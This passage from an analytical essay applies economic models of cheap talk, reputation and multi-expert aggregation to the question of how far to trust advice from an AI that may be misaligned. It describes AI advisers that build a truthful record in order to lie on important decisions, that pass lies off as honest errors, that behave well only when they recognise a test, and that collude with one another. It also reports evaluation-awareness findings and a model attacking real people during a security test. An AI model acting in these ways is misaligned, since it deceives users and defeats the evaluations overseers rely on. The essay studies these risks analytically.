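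If an adversarial adviser lies in the first auction, it costs the buyer $1,000 and reveals its type, so the buyer ignores it in the second. If it tells the truth first, the buyer gains $1,000, trusts it again in the second auction and loses $10,000. Waiting to lie does more total harm whenever the second auction is worth more than twice the first, as it is here. Every adviser therefore tells the truth in the first auction, and α is still 0.6 when the second begins.

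The buyer gains something from the enemy's patience, because the first auction earns a guaranteed $1,000, while a single auction of that size with no others to follow would earn $200 on average.

If α starts at 0.4, the adversarial adviser has to build up its reputation, because a buyer who still holds that belief in the second auction has no reason to follow its report. In equilibrium, it lies in the first auction one time in three. A true report then raises α to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔) = 0.5, at which the second report is worth nothing to the buyer, who does equally well by following it or tossing a coin. The buyer follows the second report one time in five and otherwise tosses a coin, which makes the adversarial adviser indifferent between lying in the first auction and waiting to lie in the second.

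Sobel's enemy behaves much like this over a longer series. It tells the truth while the stakes are low and lies when a decision is important enough to justify losing its reputation. Someone who has asked an AI a thousand minor questions therefore knows little about how it will answer an important one. A truthful record is better evidence that the AI is not a misaligned one that cares only about the current answer, since such an AI has no reason to wait for a more important question before lying.

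### Lies that pass for honest errors

The enemy in Sobel's model can profit from only one lie, because the receiver then recognizes it as a lie. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to senders with imperfect information, such as company insiders and financial journalists who trade on the effects of their own announcements. Even an honest forecaster is sometimes wrong, so a dishonest one can mislead the market repeatedly without anyone being sure that it lied.

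Suppose an aligned adviser is right 80% of the time. A misaligned adviser with the same evidence reverses its report on one question in ten, so it is right 74% of the time. A wrong report lowers α, the buyer's probability that the adviser is aligned, only from 0.6 to 0.54. If the adviser is aligned, the buyer needs about 420 checked reports, on average, to raise α from 0.6 to 0.99. The buyer would need only about five if a misaligned adviser always reversed its report.

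The misaligned adviser can choose when to lie, so it will lie where that does the most harm. A buyer who suspects this can keep a separate record for the most important tenth of the questions. On those, the misaligned adviser is right only 20% of the time, and about five reports are again enough to tell which type the adviser is. But by then the buyer has made five of the most important decisions using advice from an adviser that may be misaligned.

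Lies are easier to detect when honest errors are rare. If aligned advisers are right 99% of the time, a single wrong answer from this mixture lowers α from 0.6 to 0.12. Better information therefore makes a misaligned adviser more dangerous, but also makes its lies harder to pass off as honest errors.

### When a well-meaning adviser avoids looking biased

Well-meaning advisers can also distort their reports to protect their records. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Morris considers an adviser who wants what the decision maker wants but knows that others in the same position are biased toward one answer. In Morris's example, a social scientist concludes that an affirmative action policy is a mistake. Saying so might make the scientist look racist, and the decision maker would then discount the scientist's later advice.

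In the auction, suppose α is 0.6 and a misaligned adviser always says "yes". The adviser's evidence about the first painting is right 80% of the time. If aligned advisers report honestly, a "no" proves that the adviser is aligned. A "yes" lowers α to 0.55 if the painting turns out to be genuine and to 0.23 if it turns out to be fake. Even a correct "yes" damages the adviser's reputation, because misaligned advisers say "yes" to every genuine painting and aligned ones miss some.

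Now suppose a second auction follows, in which a genuine painting earns the buyer $10,000, a fake loses $40,000, and the adviser knows for certain which it is. As shown in the section on misaligned senders, the buyer will bid on a "yes" only if α is at least 0.75. An adviser that honestly said "yes" in the first auction has therefore lost its influence, which would have been worth $5,000 to the buyer on average. If a right decision in the first auction is worth $1,000 more than a wrong one, a false "no" there costs the buyer only $600 on average. So an adviser that cares about the buyer's total will say "no" in the first auction even when it believes the painting is genuine.

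A misaligned adviser can make the same calculation and also say "no". The buyer then learns nothing from the answer about the painting or the adviser. Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice in the first period conveys no information.

Dworczak and Smolin's aligned sender can't do this, because it always reports its belief. But an AI whose training rewarded it for seeming trustworthy might well learn to do it, and its record would then make its advice look better than it was.

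### Endless messages about one question

All these records depend on the buyer finding out which reports were true. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) consider receivers who get an endless series of messages about one question and must act before they learn the answer.

Suppose a laboratory repeatedly tests a painting, each test is right 75% of the time, and only the adviser sees the results. An aligned adviser passes on each result, while an adversarial one reverses it. After thousands of messages, the adviser has reported "genuine" 75% of the time. Either the painting is genuine and the adviser is aligned, or the painting is fake and the adviser is adversarial. More messages can't distinguish these two cases. With α at 0.6 and even prior odds, the first "genuine" message raises the buyer's belief that the painting is genuine to 0.55, and all later messages together raise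 it only to 0.6.

An adviser that pushes for a bid instead ignores the tests and says "genuine" at random 75% of the time, the rate at which a truthful adviser would say it about a genuine painting. The buyer's belief then ends at 1/(2 − α), or 0.71, the same as after a single "yes" from an adviser that knows the answer. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) point out in an earlier version of the paper that, in general, the outcomes of the endless game match those of a one-message game with a fully informed sender. A long, detailed answer from one AI can therefore make up for weak evidence but not for a low α.

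Cheng and Hsiaw's receivers may also disagree about the adviser, in which case the same message can move their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose two bidders start with even odds that a painting is genuine, and the adviser says it is. A bidder who puts α at 0.8 becomes 80% sure that the painting is genuine, while one who puts α at 0.2 becomes 80% sure that it is a fake. This happens even if the adviser is aligned. Doing the opposite of the advice, as the second bidder does, can help when most of the audience trusts the adviser, because an adversarial adviser then keeps lying.

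Limiting the number of messages can help such an audience. Suppose the bidders trust the adviser and lean slightly toward "genuine", but the auction organizer gives the painting a 20% chance of being genuine and the adviser a 30% chance of being aligned. By the organizer's estimate, the bidders will be right 20% of the time with no messages and 30% of the time with endless messages. With one message they will be right 40% of the time, because an adversarial adviser that reverses a single test result tells the truth by accident whenever the test is wrong.

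Letting receivers pay to check the facts doesn't stop doublespeak in this model, because too few of them choose to. A sender's concern for its reputation can stop it. But some senders care enough about their reputation to rule out doublespeak and not enough to be honest, which leaves only babbling.

### Distrust of both steady and revised advice

An adviser may revise its advice on a question as it gathers evidence. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studies what a receiver should infer from advice that changes and from advice that stays the same.

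In their game, a hidden pot is blue or red, and three of its five balls match its color. Each round, the adviser draws a ball three times, putting it back each time, and recommends a color. The guesser then names a color and learns nothing about the pot until the end. The adviser is either unbiased, paid whenever the guesser says "blue", or paid whenever the guesser says "red".

A biased adviser never changes its advice, so a reversal proves that the adviser is unbiased. But a reversal also means that the balls the adviser has drawn favor the new color by at most three, which supports no more than 77% confidence in that color. Advice that stays the same might be based on much stronger evidence or on no evidence at all.

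If half the advisers are unbiased, a first-round report of "blue" justifies 57% confidence that the pot is blue. A second "blue" raises that only to 59%, whereas "red" followed by "blue" justifies 69%. At that early stage, an adviser that switched from "red" to "blue" therefore deserves more trust than one that said "blue" twice.

Kamijo and colleagues prove that a guesser with no other information should always follow the advice, however likely the adviser is to be biased. But a guesser who also draws balls privately should sometimes overrule the advice. In a ten-round game, one private draw a round is enough to justify overruling it at times, even if 96% of advisers are unbiased.

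The experiment, with 262 participants from Waseda University in Japan, found more distrust than the theory predicts. Participants with no draws of their own followed a possibly biased human adviser only about 75% of the time. They followed the advice less often after a reversal, and less often the longer the adviser repeated the same advice. When they knew the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer had this effect, but reversals still did. Participants seem to have understood that reversals are evidence of an unbiased adviser, because those who saw more of them later rated the adviser as more likely to be unbiased.

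People followed a computer adviser somewhat more often, and Kamijo and colleagues suggest that automated advice could reduce this kind of distrust. That benefit is doubtful when the computer may be misaligned, because the increase was largest, at about 15 percentage points, for biased advisers, whose recommendations carried no information about the pot. The participants also knew the program's rules and its chance of being biased, unlike users of a real AI.

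### Tests that the AI can't tell from real work

Sobel's enemy does well because it knows which decisions matter. A misaligned AI that can recognize tests has the same advantage, and will behave well until it is in use. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what happens when the AI can't tell a test from real work and can't remember earlier tests.

In their model, the AI chooses between a good action and a bad one. For an adviser, these could be a true report and a false one. The owner gains G from a good action in real use and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned AI gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one, so it would rather not be used than have to behave well. Tests don't affect either side's payoff.

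Suppose the owner runs N tests and uses the AI only if it behaves well in all of them. Each time, the AI has the same information, so it must behave well with the same probability p. Its expected payoff is

pᴺ × [R × (1 − p) − p]

If p is 0, the AI never gets through the tests. If p is 1, it gets through but then does what it dislikes. The best choice lies in between:

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

Each test therefore has a real chance of catching a misaligned AI. The table shows the results if α is 0.6 before testing and an aligned AI always passes.

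| R | Misaligned AI passes 10 tests | α after 10 passes | Misaligned AI passes 100 tests | α after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.9997 | almost never | almost 1 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.97 | almost never | almost 1 |
| 99 | 35% | 0.81 | 14% | 0.92 |

More tests always screen better, but an AI with a lot to gain from one bad action is willing to behave well for a long time to get the chance to take it. The owner doesn't know R, so even under ideal conditions it is hard to say how much a perfect record should raise α.

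Chen and colleagues call this effect *screening*. The other effect is *disciplining*, in which the uncertainty makes even a misaligned AI behave well often enough for the owner to use it. With R = 4, a misaligned AI will accept real use if it has to behave well at most 80% of the time. The owner can run many tests and require good behavior in just under 80% of them. If G = 1, using a misaligned AI then earns the owner nearly 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. At α = 0.6, the owner's total is about 0.84, compared with 0.6 from perfect screening. Disciplining is possible only when R is greater than 1/G.

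Disciplining requires the owner to commit to the rule, because the AI has no reason to behave if the owner will use it whatever the tests show. Screening needs no commitment, because the owner will want to reject the AI after seeing a bad action and to use it after seeing a long perfect record.

Forgetting matters because an AI that remembers its tests can count them. The owner could keep such an AI unsure whether it is being tested by drawing the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 99. A misaligned AI then does best to misbehave at once, and 99 times in 100 it reveals its type in a test. But when the draw is 0, the owner has to use the AI untested, and an owner with a low α would rather break the rule and run a test first. Chen and colleagues show that if the owner can't commit to a testing rule, testing an AI with full memory doesn't benefit the owner at all.

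They list three conditions for a task to suit their scheme:

- The owner can simulate it convincingly.
- The AI's choice affects what the AI cares about only in real use.
- The owner can judge the AI's choice in a test.

Advice may meet these conditions more easily than long projects. The buyer could ask about the painting for sale and ten others whose authenticity is already settled, each in a separate conversation. This works only if the AI can't tell which paintings have been settled, and a capable AI may know that from published scholarship.

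The model also leaves out what happens after a failure. If the AI expects its owner to replace it with an AI with similar aims, it has less reason to behave well in order to stay in use.

### What evaluation awareness changes

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute.

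This weakens the premise that tests look like real work, but how much depends on how often the model also suspects a test in ordinary use, which the 96% figure doesn't measure. If it suspects a test 96% of the time there too, it is as uncertain as Chen and colleagues want it to be, and that uncertainty would give a misaligned AI a reason to behave well. If it rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, a misaligned AI can behave well when suspicious and badly otherwise.

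Even then, screening can work, but the owner needs far more tests. Chen and colleagues prove that clues about the setting don't defeat screening in the long run, provided that every clue the AI might see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. Suppose real work never makes the AI suspect a test, and neither do 4% of tests. With R = 4, a misaligned AI then passes 100 tests about 17% of the time, so a perfect record raises α from 0.6 to only 0.90. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is about one in 8,000.

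If real work has some feature that no test has, the proof no longer applies. A misaligned AI can wait for that feature before misbehaving, so it can pass any number of tests without changing α. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than they expected.

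A model may also suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its score. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a significant difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions.

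A small experiment on another model fits this pattern. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what the test was about. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days on a single, rather obvious trap and calls the results very tentative. Still, if the newer model can work out a test's purpose without being told, a low cheating rate in that test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

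Developers could measure this effect directly. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of how much behavior changed or whether it improved. A buyer needs both facts to judge how far to discount a good result.

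A bad result needs less of a discount than a good one. In Chen and colleagues' model, only a misaligned AI ever takes the bad action, so one failure brings α to zero even if the AI has recognized nearly every other test. A real AI might have an excuse if it misbehaved only because it believed nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined such a case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during a security test. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

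## Consulting several advisers

The buyer can ask several advisers instead of testing one, but this helps only if the buyer hears from each of them. Suppose an auction house runs three AIs, two aligned and one misaligned, and passes on an answer from one of them at random. This is equivalent to having a single adviser whose probability of being aligned, α, is two-thirds. A buyer who hears all three answers can compare them.

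### One report from an unknown source

In *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion*, Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2025) study a single news report that two opposed parties try to control. If neither succeeds, the report honestly conveys some evidence on a yes-or-no question. A party that captures the report can publish whatever it likes. Readers don't know whether either party has captured it, or which one.

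In the auction example, suppose an honest adviser's probability that the painting is genuine is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller secretly controls 10% of advisers, and a rival dealer who wants the painting to look fake controls another 10%. Under the formula, the buyer should accept reports between 25% and 75% as they are, and treat higher reports as 75% and lower ones as 25%, much as with a trust region. In a thousand auctions, 200 of the 800 honest advisers report more than 75%, and about 175 of those paintings are genuine. The seller's 100 advisers also send high reports, but only 50 of their paintings are genuine. So 225 of the 300 paintings with high reports are genuine, or 75%.

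If adversarial advisers replaced the captured ones, the region would run only from 33% to 67%. The seller praises every painting, while an adversarial adviser praises only those that are probably fake.

The rival's influence adds to the buyer's error instead of offsetting the seller's. When the seller controls 10% of advisers and the rival controls none, the buyer's average squared error is 0.186, compared with 0.167 if every adviser is honest. The error rises to 0.204 when the rival takes over another 10%. The buyer sees only one report, so the rival's low reports can't correct the seller's high ones, and they make low reports less credible too.

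A buyer who can choose the source should consider which way it might be biased. Suppose the buyer needs to be 80% sure before bidding. If the seller controls 20% of an adviser's reports and nobody controls the rest, the buyer can never be more than 69% sure after a favorable report. If the rival controls that 20% instead, the buyer can believe a report of 90%, because the rival would never send it. Alonso and Padró i Miquel use this logic to explain why rational readers choose news sources that lean their own way. Only surprising news would change these readers' decisions, and such news is more credible from a source with no reason to invent it.

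### Several experts with known biases

Now suppose the buyer consults two advisers in turn. Both know the painting's exact value, and the buyer knows how each is biased. Krishna and Morgan (2001) show in *A model of expertise* that consulting the second adviser never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, a longer debate with rebuttals may even reveal the exact value.

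The order in which advisers report matters. Suppose two advisers both want the buyer to bid $120,000 above the value. If they report at the same time, the buyer can bid the lower of the two figures. An adviser that exaggerates alone then changes nothing, and one that understates the value lowers the bid, so both may as well tell the truth. This method fails if the second adviser hears the first one's report, because the first can add $120,000 and the second will repeat the figure. It also fails if the advisers can agree to exaggerate together. Even small differences between their estimates make it fail, because each adviser would then raise its figure in case it was the lower one.

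If one adviser wants the buyer to bid $120,000 more than the value and the other $120,000 less, simultaneous reports can also reveal the exact value. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give a general condition for this. For a painting worth up to $1 million, the two biases must add up to no more than $500,000. It is hard to choose a bid when the reports conflict. Suppose the first adviser says $700,000 and the second $500,000. The buyer can't tell which one lied, and a bid of $600,000 would suit either liar better than the bid that follows from telling the truth. The buyer has to threaten a bid that would leave either liar worse off, such as $400,000, even though neither report suggests a value that low.

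The threat works in theory because the reports never conflict in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the buyer should believe if they do. Ambrus and Takahashi also find that full revelation becomes much rarer if tiny discrepancies between reports can have only tiny effects.

In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) showed that when a decision has several dimensions, two experts can generally reveal everything, however large their conflict with the receiver. Each expert reports only on matters where its interests and the receiver's coincide. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate this with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend too much on education, and a right-wing analyst too much on the military. The policymaker bases military spending on the left-wing analyst's report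 and education spending on the right-wing analyst's, so neither analyst can increase spending on the item they favor.

Battaglini's result assumes that any combination of figures is possible, but a budget has a limit. Suppose the best plan gives 50% to education and 30% to the military. If the right-wing analyst says 80% for education and the other analyst truthfully says 30% for the military, the reports add up to 110%, and the policymaker can't tell who is lying. In this example the policymaker can threaten to spend everything on healthcare, which neither analyst wants. But if one analyst wanted more for the military and the other wanted less, no plan would be the worst for both. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is then impossible once the biases are large enough.

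The receiver may also be unsure of the advisers' biases. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) allows for uncertainty about both their size and their direction, but each bias still falls within a known range of directions. An adversarial adviser doesn't fit this model well, because the direction of its lies depends on the painting.

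*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two informed senders who want opposite decisions, where a bigger lie hurts its sender more. In some equilibria, the decision maker always learns enough to choose correctly, but these depend on implausible beliefs. In the more plausible equilibria, both senders tell the truth when the facts are extreme, because changing the decision would take too big a lie. If the two senders are otherwise alike, the decision maker should follow the more extreme report. This is nearly the opposite of clipping, which assumes that an extreme lie hurts the sender no more than a moderate one.

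### Three advisers of unknown type

Usually the buyer doesn't know whether an adviser is biased at all. Suppose each of three advisers is aligned with probability 0.7, all of them know whether the painting is genuine, and misaligned ones always report the opposite of the truth. If their types are independent, the majority is right whenever at least two are aligned:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

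If all three share one type, they always agree, and they are right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

When the advisers' types are independent, all three agree in 37% of auctions, and when they agree they are right 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because two opposing answers cancel out and leave the buyer with one adviser's answer.

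A buyer who asks three copies of one model the same question is close to the case where all advisers share a type. The copies have the same weights and so very likely the same aims. If those aims are misaligned, a vote among the copies cannot correct for them. Different prompts may make the copies behave differently, though the buyer has no reason to expect the differences to be independent. Models from different companies are safer in this respect, but they may still have similar flaws if their developers used similar data and methods.

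Suppose there is an even chance that the advisers all share a type and that otherwise their types are independent. If three advisers all say "yes", the buyer should be 76% sure that the painting is genuine. If twenty all say "yes", the buyer should be only 70% sure, because twenty independent advisers would almost never agree, so these almost certainly share a type. A split of fourteen to six would be much better evidence, because it would show that the advisers don't all share a type, and the majority would then be right 99.9% of the time.

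Adding more advisers can't remove the risk that they all share a type. If there is a 50% chance that they do, the majority of a very large panel is right about 85% of the time, compared with nearly 100% when the advisers' types are certain to be independent.

### What disagreement on a panel means

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) studies panels whose members make independent mistakes. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority of such a panel becomes more reliable as the panel grows, provided each member is right more than half the time. The arithmetic is the same as for independent advisers that might be misaligned, with each adviser's accuracy in place of α.

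They point out that larger panels also disagree more often. They count a panel as divided if at least two members are on each side. With an accuracy of 0.7, fourteen is the smallest panel that is divided at least as often as its majority is right. At 0.8 or higher, no panel size has this property. But even with twenty advisers and an accuracy of 0.9, when the majority is wrong less than once in 100,000 questions, the panel is divided 61% of the time. A user who treats any division as a sign of failure will therefore ignore a lot of good advice.

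The size of the majority still matters. With fourteen advisers and an accuracy of 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% when the vote is eight to six.

If a panel's members disagree less than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability, they probably make some of the same errors. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of leading models disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions, but they caution that shared training data and the number of possible answers affect these rates. Measuring disagreement can't reveal shared aims that have not yet affected the answers, because misaligned models that are waiting for an important decision may make quite different mistakes on ordinary questions.

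### When misaligned advisers collude

For a yes-or-no question, misaligned advisers with independent types gain nothing by colluding against a buyer who follows the majority. If most of the advisers are aligned, the majority is right whatever the others do. If most are misaligned, they can mislead the buyer by each lying, without coordinating.

Collusion makes a big difference when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose 100 advisers, 40 of them aligned, each name one of ten possible painters. If each misaligned adviser picks a wrong painter at random, each wrong painter gets about seven votes and the right one gets 40, so the buyer can easily see the answer. But if the misaligned advisers coordinate, they can give one wrong painter 60 votes.

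A buyer who expected this could choose the painter with 40 votes. The colluders' best response is to give one wrong painter exactly 40 votes and scatter their other 20. The buyer then guesses between two names and is right half the time, which is still better than the 10% chance of being right when guessing among all ten.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) looks for a rule for combining experts' reports that works against such collusion. The paper assumes that at most *k* of *n* experts are adversarial, and that these adversaries know the truth and the other reports and can coordinate. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in ways the receiver doesn't know. The paper measures a rule by its *regret*, which is how much worse the rule does than someone who knows those correlations and sees only the honest reports.

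When reports are yes-or-no and the loss is proportional to the error, the best rule drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averages the rest. Suppose seven of ten advisers say "yes", three say "no", and two of the ten may be adversarial. Dropping two "yes" and two "no" reports leaves five "yes" and one "no", for a forecast of 5/6. If the receiver needs a decision instead of a forecast, the best rule is to follow one of the six remaining advisers, chosen at random.

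The rule is optimal only if the share of adversaries is below a limit that depends on the advisers' accuracy. Its worst-case regret depends on that share and not on the number of advisers, so a group of 1,000 that includes 200 adversaries gives no better guarantee than a group of ten that includes two. Having a larger number of honest advisers doesn't necessarily help, because in the worst case their errors may be correlated.

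The buyer also has to choose *k*. If α is 0.9 and ten advisers have independent types, at most three are misaligned 98.7% of the time. If they all share a type, there is a 10% chance that all ten are misaligned, and dropping the most extreme reports won't help.

### Competition between misaligned AIs

The majority rule needs enough aligned advisers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that a user may get nearly the benefit of an aligned AI even if none of the available AIs is aligned. The condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' aims comes close to the user's own. Let u be the user's payoff from an action in a given state and Uᵢ the payoff of AI number i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and state

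|Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ + c − u| ≤ ε

In the paper's main example, each of several medical AIs favors good treatment for patients but also its sponsor's drugs. Each drug has only one maker, so the biases toward sponsors offset one another when averaged across the AIs.

In one version of their model, each developer first fixes how its AI will behave. The user observes this, then chooses the AI with the highest expected payoff and uses it as well as possible. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, the user's expected payoff is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would provide.

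If the user did worse than that, any developer could get the user to choose its AI by making it behave like an aligned one. In equilibrium no developer wants to do this, so each must expect at least as high a payoff from the current outcome as from the aligned one. The same is then true of the weighted average of their payoffs. Apart from the constant, that average differs from the user's payoff by at most ε, so the current outcome can be at most 2ε worse for the user than the aligned one.

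Suppose two medical AIs each value the right treatment at 1 and a prescription for their own sponsor's drug at an extra 0.24. If every patient needs one of the two drugs, the average extra is always 0.12, which the constant accounts for, so ε is 0. If some patients need no drug, the average extra is 0.12 with a prescription and 0 without one, so ε is 0.06. The guarantee then allows the doctor to lose up to 0.12, because both sponsors benefit from more prescribing. With six AIs, each with a different sponsor, this limit falls to 0.04.

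Competition therefore helps when the AIs' aims conflict, but not when they all share a distortion. If every AI aims to keep its users chatting, any weighted average of their aims will include that goal. The condition can still hold if one AI is adversarial, because that AI can be given zero weight, but it fails if all of them are.

Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and generated 100 variants of its prompt to stand in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination of the variants had about 52% less squared error than the best single variant. For movie ratings by real people, the reduction was 71% to 75%, although a simple average did worse than the best single variant. Combinations of nine language models' survey answers also matched individual people's opinions better than any single model's did.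 These tests support the condition on aims. However, the researchers chose the weights using answers they already had, and they did not test whether real companies would compete as the theorem assumes.

A larger problem, which Yachbes and Tardos's bound shares, is that users must know how each AI will behave. A buyer who knew that would have little need for α. Choosing an AI after a trial period approximates the model only if the AI behaves the same way afterwards. Collina and colleagues note that cheap talk may become the better model as AIs adapt more over time.

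### Advisers who only want to be chosen

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) considers two speakers, each of whom cares only about being picked by the listener as the better informed. One is an expert who knows the truth, and the other knows nothing. The paper's main application is training chatbots by having people compare two answers and reward one.

Suppose a painting at auction is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $1 million, and the buyer's own estimate is off by at most $100,000. Two AIs, one of them an expert, each name a value. In the best equilibrium for the buyer, the expert tells the truth and the other AI picks a figure at random from the whole range. If only one figure is within $100,000 of the buyer's estimate, it must be the expert's. If both are, each is equally likely to be the expert's. Overall, the buyer identifies the expert about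 91% of the time.

When both figures are plausible, the buyer has to favor the more extreme one. If the buyer tossed a coin, a speaker could improve its chances by naming a value near the middle, which is more likely to fit the buyer's estimate. Favoring the more extreme figure removes this advantage, so the expert reports honestly. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of questioning the speakers, including a longer debate, would identify the expert more often.

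This result assumes that neither speaker wants the buyer to make a mistake and that exactly one speaker is informed. If the buyer already trusts one speaker more, or some values are more common than others, the uninformed speaker may avoid extreme claims and say what sounds likely.

### When a second adviser is worth having

In the earlier example, two advisers each have α = 0.7 and always lie if misaligned. If their types are independent and they agree, they are right 84% of the time. If they disagree, the buyer is back to even odds. On average the buyer is right 70% of the time, the same as with one adviser. A second opinion is useful here only if agreement would change the decision.

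A second adviser helps a buyer who earns $10,000 from a genuine painting and loses $40,000 on a fake. One "yes" isn't enough to justify a bid, so a single adviser is worth nothing to this buyer. Bidding only when both advisers say "yes" earns an average of $650 per lot.

The second adviser can be somewhat less trustworthy than the first and still help this buyer, as long as its type is independent and its α is above about 0.63. But if there is more than a 21% chance that the two share a type, even a second adviser with α at 0.7 doesn't help, because two "yes" answers would leave the buyer less than 80% sure. So an independent adviser with α at 0.65 is a better choice than another copy of the first.

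Knowing which way a misaligned adviser would lie also helps. Suppose α is 0.6 and misaligned advisers always say "yes". A "no" from either of two independent advisers is conclusive, and a buyer with equal stakes is right 92% of the time, compared with 80% with one adviser. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second expert with the same bias was useless because both experts were certain to be biased, whereas here either might be aligned.

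If the second adviser would instead always say "no" when misaligned, the buyer with equal stakes is still right only 80% of the time. But this second adviser is the better one for the buyer who fears fakes, because its "yes" proves that the painting is genuine. That buyer earns an average of $3,000 per lot by following this adviser alone, compared with $1,800 with two advisers that might be pushing for a bid.

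## Experiments with language models and with people

The theory in the earlier sections assumes that a misaligned adviser distorts its reports as cleverly as it can and that the receiver discounts them correctly. Experiments cast some doubt on both assumptions.

### Language models with a known bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the adviser in the bidding game. Each prompt described the game as an auction, gave the painting's value, both sides' payoff formulas and the bias, and asked for one short message to the buyer. Some prompts told the model to maximize its own payoff, and others stressed accurate and honest communication. Eight models wrote about 39,600 messages, with biases from zero to $120,000.

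At a bias of $120,000, the adviser in the most informative equilibrium says only whether the value is above or below $260,000. The models instead typically gave an exact figure equal to the true value plus the bias, such as "$420,000" for a painting worth $300,000. Their messages averaged 0.82 on a scale where babbling scores 0 and exact reports score 1, compared with 0.18 in the equilibrium. The average excludes Llama 3.3, which broke the required format too often. Stressing honesty made almost no difference.

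A buyer who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the exact value. Even a buyer who believes the figure, and so always overbids by $120,000, has a squared error of 0.0144, less than half the 0.035 of the two-interval equilibrium. The exaggeration wouldn't last against a buyer who adjusts for it, but each model wrote only one message and got no reply. Adding the bias once is the best strategy against a buyer who believes every figure, and the models may have treated the buyer that way.

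To see whether the models could have been more strategic, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. When a prompt instead gave a number too high for any equilibrium, only Gemini 3.5 Flash named an interval from the true equilibrium more than rarely, in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other reasoning models may just have been filling in a formula from their training data.

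Using intervals usually lowered the models' own payoffs. The simulated buyer used the whole set of messages to infer what each kind meant and corrected for any exaggeration, so the adviser gained nothing by being vague. The experiment therefore can't show what these models would do when being vague benefits the adviser.

People playing this game in the laboratory also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which Cai and Wang found this and also found that, as expected, players share less information as the two sides' preferences diverge.

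If misaligned advisers only ever added a fixed amount, a partly trusting buyer could subtract the expected bias from every figure. With α at 0.6 and a possible bias of $120,000, the buyer would subtract $48,000 and have an average squared error of about 0.0035, a tenth of the error in the two-interval equilibrium. But the buyer would have to know the size of the bias, which in this experiment came from the prompt.

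### Advisers that learn from reward

An adviser that trains on its own results can learn how buyers respond to it. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analyzed such an adviser mathematically and in simulations. Their adviser is a simple learning program, not a language model. For each possible value of the painting, it keeps a running estimate of what each message earns. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. The buyer always knows how the program currently chooses messages and makes the best bid given the message.

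When the program and the buyer want the same thing, babbling doesn't last. Suppose the program happens to send one message slightly more often for $200,000 paintings than for others. The buyer then bids a little closer to $200,000 after seeing that message. The program therefore earns more by using it for those paintings and less by using it for very different ones, which strengthens the association. With 21 possible values, every outcome the program can settle on provides at least 98% of the benefit of exact reports.

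In the main simulations it never reached 100%. Because the program sometimes sends a message at random, the buyer responds to every message a little cautiously. The program then gains by exaggerating slightly, and the highest and lowest values end up sharing messages.

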